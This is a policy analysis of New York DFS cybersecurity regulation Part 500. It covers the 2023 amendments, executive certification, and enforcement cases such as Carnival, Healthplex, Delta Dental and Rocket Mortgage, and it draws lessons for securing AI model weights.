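- **Endpoint detection and response**, software that watches laptops, servers and other devices for unusual activity. It must be able to detect *lateral movement*, when an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others.
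- **Central logging and alerting**, which collects records from many systems in one place so that staff can connect events that look harmless separately.

The CISO may approve equivalents for the last two controls, but not for privileged access management.

SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute wanted to abolish the category and let each firm use its own risk assessment to decide whether it needs these tools. Failing that, they suggested raising the thresholds to $50 million in New York revenue plus either 4,000 employees or $4 billion in worldwide revenue. In a reply the Chamber reproduces, DFS conceded that size doesn't by itself indicate a firm's exposure to risk. It kept the category because large firms have more complicated systems, may do more damage if breached, and can better afford the controls.

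A size test is reasonable for banks and insurers, where the amount of sensitive data tends to grow with the business. It is also easy to check and hard to dispute. But it would miss a small company holding one extremely valuable file, so it would need some adjustment for AI developers.

### Who audits the largest firms

The audit requirement changed more than any other during negotiations. According to SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute, the informal draft of July 2022 would have allowed internal auditors. The November draft required an annual external audit and a risk assessment by outside experts every three years.

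Trade groups objected to both requirements. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute wrote that a full review of a large firm's program could take up to nine months, and that external auditors unfamiliar with a firm had caused delays and made inaccurate findings. They also questioned whether external auditors are more independent, since a firm often pays them out of its security budget, while its internal auditors don't answer to the CISO. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members had an interest in the result, expressed "serious concerns" about the external-only definition.

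DFS made concessions in two steps. The redraft dropped the outside risk assessment and allowed internal auditors, but kept the yearly audit schedule. The final text removed the schedule too. A Class A company must now "design and conduct independent audits of its cybersecurity program based on its risk assessment". The auditors may be internal or external, but must be free to make decisions without influence from the firm or its owners, managers or employees. Internal auditors may find this standard hard to meet because their salary and promotion depend on the firm.

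The larger weakness is that the risk assessment now determines how often a firm holds audits and what they cover, even though an audit should catch a bad risk assessment. A company that underestimates its risks can use that mistaken assessment to justify fewer and narrower audits. DFS can still ask to see the company's reasoning, but the mistake could go unnoticed if it doesn't.

### Ransom payments, violations and penalties

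A firm that pays an extortion demand connected with a cyberattack must now notify DFS within 24 hours of paying. Within 30 days it must also explain in writing why it had to pay, what alternatives it considered, and how it checked that the payment was legal. That check includes the federal sanctions rules administered by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, because the criminals may be on a sanctions list.

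SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute called this "punitive rather than constructive" and predicted that firms would become less willing to share information during an attack. They suggested that DFS collect technical evidence about the attackers instead. The Chamber feared that firms would have to consult the sanctions office during a crisis. DFS replied that the reporting period starts only when the firm pays, that the rule doesn't require consultation beforehand, and that it could ask for technical evidence separately. The amendment doesn't forbid ransom payments, but it makes the firm defend the decision to its regulator afterwards, which gives executives a reason to consider the alternatives first.

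DFS also rewrote section 500.20, on enforcement. A single prohibited act, or a single failure to meet an obligation, is now a violation. The section gives two examples:

- failing to secure nonpublic information, or to prevent unauthorized access to it, because of noncompliance with any section of Part 500;
- materially failing to comply with any section for any 24-hour period.

DFS added "material" to the second example in June 2023, after complaints that firms would have to report every brief lapse. The change concedes less than it appears to, because the examples don't limit the general rule. DFS could still treat a minor or shorter failure as a violation, though it would presumably give such cases low priority.

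In setting a penalty, the superintendent must consider fifteen listed factors and anything else that justice and the public interest require. The listed factors include the firm's good faith, its history of violations, its financial resources, the harm to consumers, and whether it ignored problems that examiners had already pointed out. The November draft said only that the superintendent "may" consider such factors. The amendment does not set penalty amounts, which come from New York's banking, insurance and financial services laws.

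The Chamber strongly opposed these provisions as part of a "prescribe-and-penalize" approach and argued that being attacked by criminals shouldn't be illegal. Under the final text, a breach counts as a violation only if it resulted from noncompliance. The Chamber's better argument, about incentives, was that if DFS believed its requirements worked, firms that followed them should get legal protection after a breach, including from private lawsuits. It pointed to a 2018 Ohio law that gives businesses a defense against some data-breach claims if their security plans follow an accepted standard.

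DFS refused, mainly because protecting firms that admitted noncompliance would encourage them to file admissions just to avoid enforcement. As the Chamber complained, this didn't address its request, which was to protect firms that comply. DFS said elsewhere that a compliant firm would face no penalty under Part 500, but that doesn't protect the firm from private lawsuits. Ohio dealt with those by statute, and New York would probably have to do the same.

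### The phase-in

DFS gave firms up to two years to comply, with the longest periods for some of the most laborious changes:

- **November 1, 2023:** the new provisions on violations and penalties.
- **December 1, 2023:** incident notices, ransom-payment notices and the revised annual filing.
- **April 29, 2024:** everything without a date of its own, including yearly risk assessments, penetration tests and Class A audits.
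- **November 1, 2024:** board duties, encryption, incident and recovery plans, protected backups, and the revised small-business exemption.
- **May 1, 2025:** vulnerability scans, access controls, protection against malicious software, and the technical controls for Class A companies.
- **November 1, 2025:** multi-factor authentication and asset inventories.

The November 2022 draft would have allowed 18 months to meet its narrower multi-factor authentication requirement. When DFS extended the requirement to everyone, it also added six months to the deadline.

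Each annual filing covers the previous calendar year, so the filing due in April 2026 covered universal multi-factor authentication for only two months, November and December 2025. The filing due on April 15, 2027 will be the first to cover it for a full year. So far, there is very little evidence on whether this requirement, the amendment's most ambitious, works.

### Why DFS moved toward named controls

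SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute identified the amendment's main tension, which was that DFS demanded more thorough risk assessments while leaving firms fewer decisions to base on them. The two groups thought firms that assessed their risks better should get more freedom. DFS replied that firms could still tailor their compliance to their risks, provided they met a common baseline.

DFS may have raised the baseline because firms had used their discretion badly, which would have to be checked against the enforcement record. It may also have done so because the controls had become cheap and common enough that few firms had a good reason to go without them. DFS's replies support the second explanation. DFS noted that many authenticator apps are free, that free or low-cost encryption is widely available, and that common software often has encryption built in. On this view, discretion was useful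 in 2017 because firms' circumstances differed, and it became less useful as those differences shrank.

The Chamber objects that named controls encourage a "compliance mindset", in which executives believe they are safe because they have done what the rule lists. It also reported a finance professional's account of a 2016 industry survey, in which security chiefs' teams spent 40% of their time on compliance. That figure predates Part 500 and covers every regulator's demands, so it doesn't measure the amendment's burden. Some compliance work, such as removing a former employee's access, is also security work. But security teams have limited time, so the industry's complaint about yearly schedules was fair. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute listed eight yearly duties in the redraft, from penetration tests to staff training, and asked for a three-year minimum instead. DFS kept seven of them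 yearly and removed the yearly requirement only for the audit.

DFS kept its requirements for what firms must do but relaxed its rules on who must check that they do it. This was an odd choice, because a required control does little good if a firm installs it on most of its systems and overlooks the rest.

The history also suggests that a regulator can start with broad duties and name specific controls once there is enough agreement on them. But this was slow. Universal multi-factor authentication became compulsory more than eight years after Part 500 first took effect, and more than three years after DFS circulated its informal draft. Such a delay is harder to accept for model weights, because their theft can't be undone. Regulators writing a rule for AI developers would therefore have good reason to name well-established controls from the start, and to leave discretion for protections specific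 to model weights where experts still disagree about what works.

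## What do executives certify, and what does signing change?

By April 15 each year, a firm covered by Part 500 must send DFS one of two statements about the previous calendar year. A *certification of material compliance* states that the firm "materially complied" with the regulation. An *acknowledgment of noncompliance* states that it didn't and explains where it fell short.

Under Section 500.17(b) of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulation, a firm must base its certification on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance, which can include reports from employees and outside vendors. If the evidence shows a material failure, the firm must file the acknowledgment instead, identifying every section it materially failed to follow, describing the nature and extent of the failure, and either confirming that it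 has fixed the problem or giving a timeline. For unfinished repairs, DFS asks on the online form for an estimated completion date and warns that it may want a more detailed timeline, according to Data Counsel's *Are You Ready for It?* (2024).

The firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign whichever form the firm files. If the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for the security program signs instead. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years, including a list of everything that needed material improvement and what the firm did about it. Data Counsel reports that DFS has told firms not to send these records with the filing, though DFS can ask for them later.

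DFS has occasionally relaxed the deadline. In 2026 it gave insurance agencies until May 15 if they could document trouble setting up accounts on its filing system, according to *NYDFS Grants 30-Day Grace Period on Cyber Filing and License Renewals* (2026) from Big I New York, a trade association.

### The 2017 form

The original filing gave firms no way to report noncompliance. On NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance* form, the board or a senior officer certified that they had reviewed documents "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the firm's cybersecurity program complied. The first filings were due on February 15, 2018.

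Then-superintendent Vullo said the annual review behind the filing was supposed to assess a program's "achievements, deficiencies and overall compliance" (Insurance Journal, 2018), but the form had no space for deficiencies. The 2017 rule required firms to document areas that needed material improvement, but DFS would see those documents only if it asked.

It was also unclear whether a firm could certify after fixing a problem. Pivot Point Security (2018), a consulting firm's blog, quotes DFS guidance that a firm could certify only if it complied with every applicable requirement "at the time of certification". By that wording, a firm that repaired a gap in January could arguably sign in February. Data Counsel reads the old rule more strictly, as barring certification after any lapse during the year, however minor or brief. Under either reading, a firm with an unrepaired gap had to miss the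 filing or sign something untrue. Such a firm can now file truthfully by using the acknowledgment, which DFS added in 2023.

### What counts as material

"Material" is not among the 19 terms that Part 500 defines. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Part 500 has no equivalent test, and nobody outside DFS normally reads the filings.

Data Counsel reports that DFS, in its answers to public comments, said materiality depends on many factors, including a failure's severity and duration, and that several immaterial failures can add up to a material one. DFS also wrote that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance", which Levine hoped it would remember.

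According to JD Supra, DFS noted that a firm that has violated Part 500 may still be able to certify material compliance. This helps answer a worry SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute raised in August 2023, that one bad 24-hour period would rule out certification for the whole year. But DFS hasn't said how many bad days are too many, or whether a serious failure affecting 2% of a firm's computers counts as material. InsureReinsure (2026) calls material compliance a judgment call that each firm makes in light of its risk assessment, and advises firms to document it carefully.

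### Four months without a second factor

Suppose an insurer discovers in February 2027 that employees of a subsidiary logged in with only a password from March through June 2026. A software change had switched off the second factor, and nobody had approved a substitute for it. A technician restored the second factor in July but didn't tell the CISO.

The insurer must first work out whose systems the employees were using, because Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication for access to a covered entity's information systems. If the subsidiary has no New York license and its staff can't reach the insurer's systems, the lapse may fall outside the rule. If the subsidiary is itself a covered entity, it may have to file its own statement, although a wholly owned subsidiary is exempt to the extent that its parent's security program covers it. In this example, the subsidiary relies on the insurer's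 program and its staff use the insurer's systems, so the insurer's filing has to account for the lapse.

Going without a required control for four months is a violation. Whether it is material depends largely on what an intruder with a stolen password could have reached. If the lapse affected six people using an isolated room-booking system, the insurer could probably certify. The insurer would struggle to defend a certification if the lapse affected 300 claims handlers with remote access to policyholders' Social Security numbers, because a serious weakness would have lasted a third of the year. Log-in records showing no sign of misuse would help its case, though the insurer might only have been lucky.

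The insurer also has to consider the lapse together with its other failures. If it also skipped its yearly access review, the two failures might be material together even if neither was material on its own.

The table compares the insurer's options.

| | Certification of material compliance | Acknowledgment of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| What it tells DFS | The insurer materially complied with Part 500 during 2026. It doesn't mention the lapse. | The insurer didn't materially comply with section 500.12. Staff at one subsidiary used only passwords for four months, and the insurer fixed this in July. |
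| What should be on record | The accounts affected, what they could reach, the search for misuse, the repair, and the reasons for calling the lapse immaterial | The same facts about the lapse and repair, plus plans and dates for any remaining work |
| Risk to the insurer | DFS finds the lapse later and challenges both the security failure and the filing | DFS has a written admission and may investigate |
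| Risk to the signers | Possible personal liability if the statement is false, especially if they knew the facts | Lower, unless they understate what happened |

Both signers would know about this lapse before April 15, so neither could claim ignorance. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* warns that DFS can act on a false statement separately from the underlying security violation, and that the person certifying could be personally liable. Part 500 doesn't specify that liability. It puts the filing duty on the covered entity, and its penalty factors mostly concern the entity's conduct, including whether it provided false or misleading information. A claim against an individual would therefore probably rely on other law, such as New York's penal law, which makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement.

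A signer who reached a reasonable conclusion and recorded the reasons is in a much better position than one who knew the lapse was serious and certified anyway. DFS might still disagree with the first signer's conclusion, but it would struggle to show that the signer was dishonest.

If the insurer discovered the lapse in May instead, the executives might have signed an incorrect statement in good faith. Section 500.17(b) contains no procedure for correcting one. Incorrect certifications can also span several years. National Law Review reports that DFS found Healthplex had improperly certified compliance for each year from 2018 through 2021. Healthplex made those filings under the old standard, so they don't show how DFS interprets "material".

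### Why a signature might improve security

A bank's chief executive can approve a new product, delay replacing an old system or cut the security budget without reading a security report. Requiring the chief executive's signature is meant to make that person pay attention to security. Levine reports that DFS told commenters it wanted both the CISO, who runs the security program, and the chief executive to "sign and be involved with cybersecurity compliance".

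A chief executive who has to sign also has a reason to ask for proof. The CISO might then ask each department head to confirm in writing that the department's accounts use multi-factor authentication, and have someone test a sample. In the insurer's case, a check like this in autumn 2026 could have caught the lapse months earlier. CISOs must know what others are doing and confirm that it complies, though they don't have to supervise the work directly, according to DFS comments that JD Supra quotes.

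The certification may also make enforcement easier. To prove that a firm's security was weak, DFS may have to argue about whether the firm's risk assessment was reasonable. But if the firm certified that it had a required control and didn't, DFS can compare the statement with the facts. This works best for named controls. Proving that a firm falsely certified a "sufficient" number of security staff is much harder. The word "materially" gives firms another defense, so the 2023 wording made the certification more honest but somewhat harder to disprove. The RAISE Act has its own rules on false statements by AI developers.

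### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can tell us

There is more evidence on executive certification in accounting than in cybersecurity. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Willfully certifying a false report carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. Levine notes that requiring two signatures brought Part 500 closer to this model.

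Some of the earliest studies looked at a related order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2002, the SEC told the top executives of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by August 14. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared the market's response to companies that certified and companies that didn't, and found essentially no reaction. This suggests that investors already knew which companies to distrust.

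Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that, by contrast, the share prices of the 42 bank holding companies under the order rose by more than general market movements would explain. Perhaps certification was more informative for banks because outsiders struggle to judge the quality of their loans. But 42 companies is a small sample, and a higher share price shows only that investors felt reassured.

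The most worrying result for a security regulator comes from Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008). *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* measured two ways companies make their profits look better. One is to adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers won't pay. The other is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of the year. Adjusting estimates became steadily more common from 1987 until Sarbanes-Oxley passed, then declined significantly, while changing the business became more common. Companies seem to have switched to a method that was harder to challenge.

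That study compares periods before and after the act, so it can't separate the effect of the signatures from the effects of other changes in 2002, including tougher auditing and the publicity about Enron. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used a better design but tested a different part of the act, the requirement that managers assess and report on their internal financial controls. The SEC delayed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, so Iliev could compare small companies above and below that threshold. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, but paid much higher audit fees and lost market value overall.

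Executives on both sides of Iliev's cutoff had to sign their financial reports, so the difference between the two groups comes mostly from the work of testing and documenting controls. If Part 500 is similar, the evidence a firm has to collect before April 15 probably matters more than the signature.

Certifying financial reports is only partly comparable to certifying compliance with Part 500. An outside auditor checks a public company's accounts, while most covered entities need no independent audit of their security. Investors can read financial reports and sell their shares in response, but they don't see a private filing to a regulator, so the share-price studies have almost no bearing on Part 500. False profits also tend to be discovered eventually, when the company runs short of cash, whereas a missing security control may never be discovered if nobody exploits it.

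The switching that Cohen and colleagues found is more likely to carry over. A CISO who must certify multi-factor authentication and yearly tests will put money into those first, possibly at the expense of defenses that Part 500 doesn't name. This may be a good trade for a bank, because the named controls stop many common attacks, but it would be a worse one for an AI developer if the list left out the most important protections for model weights.

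### What critics say about the filing

SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute predicted in January 2023 that the chief executive's signature would become a "paper-pushing exercise", with the chief executive simply relying on the CISO's certification. They argued that chief executives are often a few steps removed from the security program, and in August they proposed that the CISO's direct superior sign instead.

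That distance is the main reason to require the signature, since DFS wanted to involve the person who runs the business. But the critics are right that nothing forces the chief executive to think hard. Data Counsel notes that both signers certify they have reviewed the supporting evidence. A busy executive could still count skimming a two-page summary as a review.

For small firms, the second signature often adds nothing. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* says that if the head of an insurance agency is also responsible for its security, that person signs in both spaces. It also says that 92% of Big I New York's members qualify for the small-business exemption and that most have no CISO. In separate guidance, Big I New York tells agencies to certify only if they can answer "yes" to every item on a checklist. This is stricter than the regulation, which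 allows firms to certify despite immaterial failures. The advice is probably still useful, since an owner who works through the list will at least learn what the rule requires.

A related complaint is that certification produces more legal evidence than security. Executives who may be personally liable want documents to protect themselves, and a security team that spends March collecting screenshots has less time to fix problems. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute feared that firms would have to track every minor lapse, such as a server that a scan briefly missed. The materiality standard reduces this burden, and many of the records, such as scan results and lists of who has access to what, are useful in themselves. However, a firm still has to investigate a minor lapse to know that it was minor, and there doesn't seem to be a good estimate of the total cost.

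CISOs object on more personal grounds, because they certify compliance with all of Part 500 without controlling their own budgets. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute pointed out that other departments often run backups, data retention and equipment inventories. ACC, the association of in-house lawyers, had made a similar argument about an earlier DFS proposal on a different subject. It opposed using a certification to make chief compliance officers criminally liable for failures of the whole institution.

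The board's duty to check the security budget partly addresses this. The joint filing also gives CISOs some leverage. A CISO who can't get money for a required control can refuse to sign, which leaves the chief executive to find the money or help file an acknowledgment. But a CISO who refuses risks being fired, and Part 500 contains no protection against that. It also has no rule for what happens if the two signers disagree.

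The most serious objection is that the system may punish honesty. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance gives DFS a written admission with no promise of protection. If it certifies compliance instead, DFS may never look at its records. Executives therefore have a reason to decide that a failure was immaterial when the evidence is ambiguous.

DFS counts cooperation and good faith in a firm's favor when it sets penalties, but these are only two of many factors, so a firm can't predict how much an honest filing will help. The incentive to acknowledge a failure depends heavily on the chance that DFS would otherwise discover it. According to Insurance Journal, Vullo announced in 2018 that DFS would include cybersecurity in all its examinations, which should raise that chance.

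Acknowledgments could also help criminals. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute called a detailed list of weaknesses a "roadmap" for attackers. DFS had already dropped a proposal that the filing list every area needing material improvement, but it kept the requirement that firms describe the nature and extent of each failure. The two groups had earlier questioned the department's own data security, while welcoming its decision to hire a CISO. The concern would be greater for AI developers, because a collection of filings describing unrepaired gaps in the protection of model weights would be a very attractive target. A regulator would need to keep the descriptions short or protect them unusually well.

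DFS doesn't appear to have published how many firms file acknowledgments or which sections they cite, so outsiders can't tell whether firms use the option or avoid it. A very low count could mean that nearly all firms comply or that nearly all are afraid to admit a problem. Comparing the count with what examiners find at the same firms would help distinguish the two. DFS already has both sets of records and could publish the totals without naming any firm.

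## What has enforcement found, and has security improved?

DFS settled its first Part 500 case in March 2021, four years after the rule took effect. Since then it has fined firms including a cruise line, a payment company, ten auto insurance companies and a money transmitter small enough to be exempt from most of the rule. It imposes these fines through *consent orders*, negotiated settlements in which the firm agrees to pay and DFS sets out what it found. No judge tests those findings, and the firm's lawyers can bargain over the wording. The orders are therefore a better guide to what DFS will punish than to everything that went wrong at the firm.

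### Two firms with improper certifications

Carnival, the cruise operator, had to follow Part 500 because it held New York insurance licenses. Stempel reported for Reuters that it had at least four cybersecurity events that exposed customers' personal data. *Cruise Line Operator Settles NYDFS Cybersecurity Violations* reports that DFS found violations of the sections on the security program, multi-factor authentication, staff training and incident notices. Because of these failures, DFS also treated Carnival's certifications for 2018, 2019 and 2020 as improper. Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Penalizes Cruise Ship Operator* (2022) notes that Carnival's CISO had signed them.

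Carnival paid $5 million in June 2022, four times what it paid in a separate settlement with a group of other states. It promised not to deduct the penalty from its taxes or seek reimbursement. It also gave up its New York insurance licenses, as JD Supra reports. This ended DFS's authority over Carnival's security, since Part 500 applies only to firms that hold or need a license. A cruise line can operate without selling insurance in New York, but a state-chartered bank can't operate without its charter.

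An employee of Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, got an email about a fake fax and entered a password to read it. The password gave an intruder access to a mailbox with more than 100,000 emails from 20 years, Paul Hastings reports. Multi-factor authentication might well have stopped the intruder. But Healthplex failed to require it for reading email on the web after moving to a new email system in 2021, according to Steptoe. The company also had no policy for deleting old email, although Part 500 requires firms to dispose of nonpublic information they no longer need. It took more than four months to tell DFS about the breach.

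Healthplex paid $2 million in August 2025 and agreed to have an independent auditor check its multi-factor authentication. Willkie (2025) reports that the amount reflected the company's cooperation and the repairs it had already begun. DFS also found that Healthplex's certifications for 2018 through 2021 were improper.

In both cases the breach, not the certification, seems to have revealed the problem, and DFS then went back to the filings. Wiley's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* lists improper certifications among the failings that often lead to penalties. But certification is supposed to make executives look for gaps before criminals find them, and it didn't do that at these two firms.

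### Delta Dental's late notice

In May 2023 a criminal group called CL0P began exploiting an unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a popular program for sending files. Between May 28 and May 30 the group stole files from the insurer Delta Dental, one of the program's many users. The software's maker announced the flaw on June 1. No patch existed at the time of the theft, so faster patching could not have prevented it.

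WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline:

- **June 1, 2023:** Delta Dental found suspicious activity and malicious files on its MOVEit servers. It cut off access and began to investigate.
- **July 6:** It found evidence that the intruders had taken files.
- **November 27:** Its investigators finished their review and counted about 60,000 stolen files, including Social Security numbers and health information.
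- **December 15:** It notified DFS.

Even if the 72 hours started only on July 6, the notice was more than five months late. Delta Dental had waited for a complete account of the theft before telling its regulator. DFS partly blamed the company's incident response plan, which was too vague about what to report and to whom.

DFS also objected to how much data was on the servers. Staff had extended the deletion period to 45 or 60 days for many folders and switched off automatic deletion for others, and Delta Dental had no written procedure for approving these changes. This was the most useful finding in the case, because a company can store less data even when it can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about.

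Delta Dental agreed to pay $2.25 million in April 2026 and, like Carnival, may not deduct the penalty or claim it from an insurer. The order requires no security fixes. DFS may have been satisfied with what the company had done since 2023, and the company must still follow Part 500.

### Order Express and its risk assessment

In September 2022, Order Express, a licensed money transmitter, noticed that its servers were having trouble connecting. Ransomware had encrypted just over half of them. The company notified DFS, which investigated and fined it $250,000 in August 2026.

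Order Express was exempt from much of Part 500 because its revenue was below $7.5 million, but it still had to assess its risks. According to Data Protection Report (2026), DFS found that its assessment didn't consider threats specific to the company or whether its existing controls were adequate. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026) identifies this as a breach of section 500.9(a).

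DFS then counted a second violation because the company had based its program on that inadequate assessment. The third violation was that the company's written policies for updating software covered only a few of the outside products it used, which left known flaws unpatched.

This case comes closest to DFS judging how well a firm used its discretion. DFS found that Order Express's assessment left out subjects that Part 500 lists, but it didn't say that the firm had ranked a risk too low or chosen the wrong safeguard. It would be harder for DFS to bring a case against a firm that covered every subject but reached foolish conclusions.

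### Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper

The most recent settlements, on November 19, 2026, involved two mortgage companies that had since merged. Mr. Cooper paid $4.75 million over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. The hackers phoned the company's help desk, pretended to be employees and asked for temporary passwords (LaMantia, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*). DFS found failures in multi-factor authentication. It also found that there had been no comprehensive risk assessment for almost four years (Insurance Journal, 2026, *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations*).

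Rocket, which acquired Mr. Cooper in 2025, paid $2 million for its own failures. DFS examiners visited in October 2021 and learned that Rocket had never reported break-ins to employees' email accounts. LaMantia counts six break-ins between December 2019 and August 2021, while Insurance Journal mentions seven late reports. Rocket also had no policy for periodically and securely disposing of customer data it no longer needed.

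Multi-factor authentication was on in three of the six email break-ins at Rocket that LaMantia describes, but employees approved the hackers' log-in requests. In the other three, a software migration had left a gap, so the hackers didn't need a second factor. Rocket broke the rule only in those three cases.

Some kinds of second factor, such as a physical security key, would have made the other three attacks much harder. A security key works only with the genuine website and has to be near the person logging in. Part 500 still accepts weaker second factors. Mr. Cooper's help desk had a related weakness in its procedure for people who say they have lost their password, and a weak procedure there can undermine an otherwise strong log-in system.

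### The other cases

Two earlier cases began with DFS examinations. A 2019 phishing attack on Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender, gave an intruder access to the mailbox of an employee who handled applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers (JD Supra). According to Debevoise (2021), the company never properly investigated whether the intruder had seen that data, did not tell DFS about the attack, and had not done a risk assessment. DFS discovered all this in a routine examination, and Goodwin (2021) reports that the company had to pay $1.5 million and carry out numerous security measures.

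OneMain, a consumer lender, let administrators share accounts and keep default passwords, as The Record's *Lender OneMain fined $4.25 million for cybersecurity lapses* reports. The company also failed to manage vendor risks and had no formal method for developing secure software. American Banker's *New York regulators fine OneMain $4.25 million over cybersecurity practices* reports that DFS found at least three breaches in the period it examined, from December 2016 to March 2020.

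The largest group of cases mostly involved auto insurers' online quote websites rather than employee log-ins. To save customers typing, some of these websites filled in details such as a driver's license number once a visitor had entered a name and a few other facts. Hackers entered other people's names and collected the numbers. Hunton reports that criminals used data taken from GEICO on 116,000 New Yorkers to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. They also got into the tools that GEICO's agents used.

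GEICO agreed in November 2024 to pay $9.75 million in a joint settlement with DFS and the state Attorney General, and Travelers agreed to pay $1.55 million, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024). LexBlog reports that DFS found weak limits on access at one company, apparently Travelers, and evidence that the company knew independent agents might be sharing log-ins.

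Eight more auto insurers settled in October 2025. InsuranceNewsNet lists their penalties, which range from $1.85 million for Hagerty to $3 million for Hartford and add up to $19.125 million. CollisionWeek's *NY Attorney General Secures $14.2 Million From Eight Insurers Over Data Breaches* (2025) reports that the Attorney General announced $14.2 million from the same eight companies, and it is unclear how the two figures overlap. The companies had to inventory the customer data on their systems, review who could reach it and improve their monitoring, according to Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025).

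The table covers 19 firms but isn't a full list. JD Supra counts OneMain as the tenth enforcement action by May 2023, and the table omits, for instance, a $4.5 million settlement with the vision insurer EyeMed in 2022.

| Settled | Firm | Case began with | Main failings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Residential Mortgage Services | Examination | Risk assessment, breach investigation, notice | $1.5 million |
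| June 2022 | Carnival | Breaches | Multi-factor authentication, training, notice, certifications | $5 million |
| May 2023 | OneMain | Examination | Vendors, access rights, software development | $4.25 million |
| November 2024 | GEICO | Breach | Protection of data in quoting tools | $9.75 million, with the Attorney General |
| November 2024 | Travelers | Breach | Access rights, shared log-ins | $1.55 million, with the Attorney General |
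| January 2025 | PayPal | Breach | Policies, staffing, multi-factor authentication | $2 million |
| August 2025 | Healthplex | Breach | Data disposal, multi-factor authentication, notice, certifications | $2 million |
| October 2025 | Eight auto insurance companies | Breaches | Protection of data in quoting tools, and notice at two firms | $19.125 million in total |
| April 2026 | Delta Dental | Breach | Data disposal, incident response, notice | $2.25 million |
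| August 2026 | Order Express | Breach | Risk assessment, program design, update policies | $250,000 |
| November 2026 | Mr. Cooper | Breach | Multi-factor authentication, risk assessment | $4.75 million |
| November 2026 | Rocket Mortgage | Examination | Multi-factor authentication, data disposal, notice | $2 million |

In the PayPal case, a company security analyst discovered the problem in December 2022. It involved customers' tax forms (Goodwin, *New York Department of Financial Services Reaches $2,000,000 Settlement*, 2025) and exposed unmasked Social Security numbers (Goodwin, *NY Department of Financial Services Announces $2 Million Settlement*, 2025).

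### DFS mostly punishes firms after a breach

Sixteen of the 19 cases began with a breach and three with an examination. But the three examined firms had also suffered breaches, so DFS fined none of these firms for weak security alone. That is a serious limitation if a regulator's main goal is to prevent breaches, as it would be with model weights.

DFS examiners may persuade many firms to fix problems without a fine, and those cases stay confidential. If so, the public record makes the system look more reactive than it is. Outsiders can't check this without the examiners' records.

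The examinations uncovered break-ins that Residential and Rocket had not reported, and that a breach-driven system would have missed. Seven of the 19 firms notified DFS late or not at all. A regulator that relies on firms to report their own incidents can't know how many never do so unless it examines them.

The cases also took a long time. Residential settled a year after its examination and PayPal just over two years after its breach. Delta Dental and Mr. Cooper took about three years, Order Express almost four, and Rocket more than five from the date of the examination. Some firms were presumably making repairs in the meantime, and DFS had to gather evidence. But other firms didn't learn which practices DFS objected to at Rocket until long after those practices had changed.

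Because of the delay, enforcement reveals very little about the 2023 amendments. Crowell's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* explains that DFS judged both Healthplex and Delta Dental under the older text. The first important case about universal multi-factor authentication, which firms had to adopt by November 2025, may not arrive until 2028 or later.

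### Which layer failed

Firms violated all three layers of the rule. At least five of the 19 violated the requirement for multi-factor authentication, a control the rule already named for people connecting from outside. Delta Dental and OneMain fell short on program elements. Delta Dental's incident plan was too vague, and OneMain had no formal method for secure development. Three firms had no risk assessment or an inadequate one.

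Most of these firms had failed to do things the 2017 rule already required, rather than used their discretion badly. Residential had no risk assessment, and Healthplex had no second factor on its web email. A longer list of required controls probably wouldn't have helped firms that hadn't done what was on the shorter one. If DFS tightened the rule in 2023 because firms had abused their freedom to choose, these cases offer only limited support for that. They more strongly support checking compliance, which DFS relaxed when it dropped the yearly audit for the largest firms.

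At both Healthplex and Rocket, multi-factor authentication failed during a software migration. This can happen by accident. An engineer might move several thousand mailboxes to a new system and lose one setting, while everything still works normally for the staff. A CISO who certifies using last year's evidence would miss the failure. A test after every major change would probably catch it, and costs little compared with the migration.

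The auto insurers are the exception, because no named control covered a website that filled in strangers' license numbers. Each company had to recognize through its own risk assessment that this convenient feature could be abused. At least ten insurers either didn't notice or didn't act, and theirs is the largest set of penalties in the table. So a list of common controls can miss the weakness that matters most in a particular business, and leaving each firm to find it doesn't guarantee that it will.

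### How much the penalties hurt

PayPal's $2 million penalty was roughly half an hour of its 2024 revenue of about $31.8 billion. Carnival's $5 million penalty was less than four hours of its 2022 revenue of about $12 billion. Order Express, the smallest firm in the table, paid by far the most in proportion to its revenue. Data Protection Report calculates from the exemption's revenue limit that the firm's $250,000 penalty was at least 3.3% of a year's revenue, or more than 12 days' worth.

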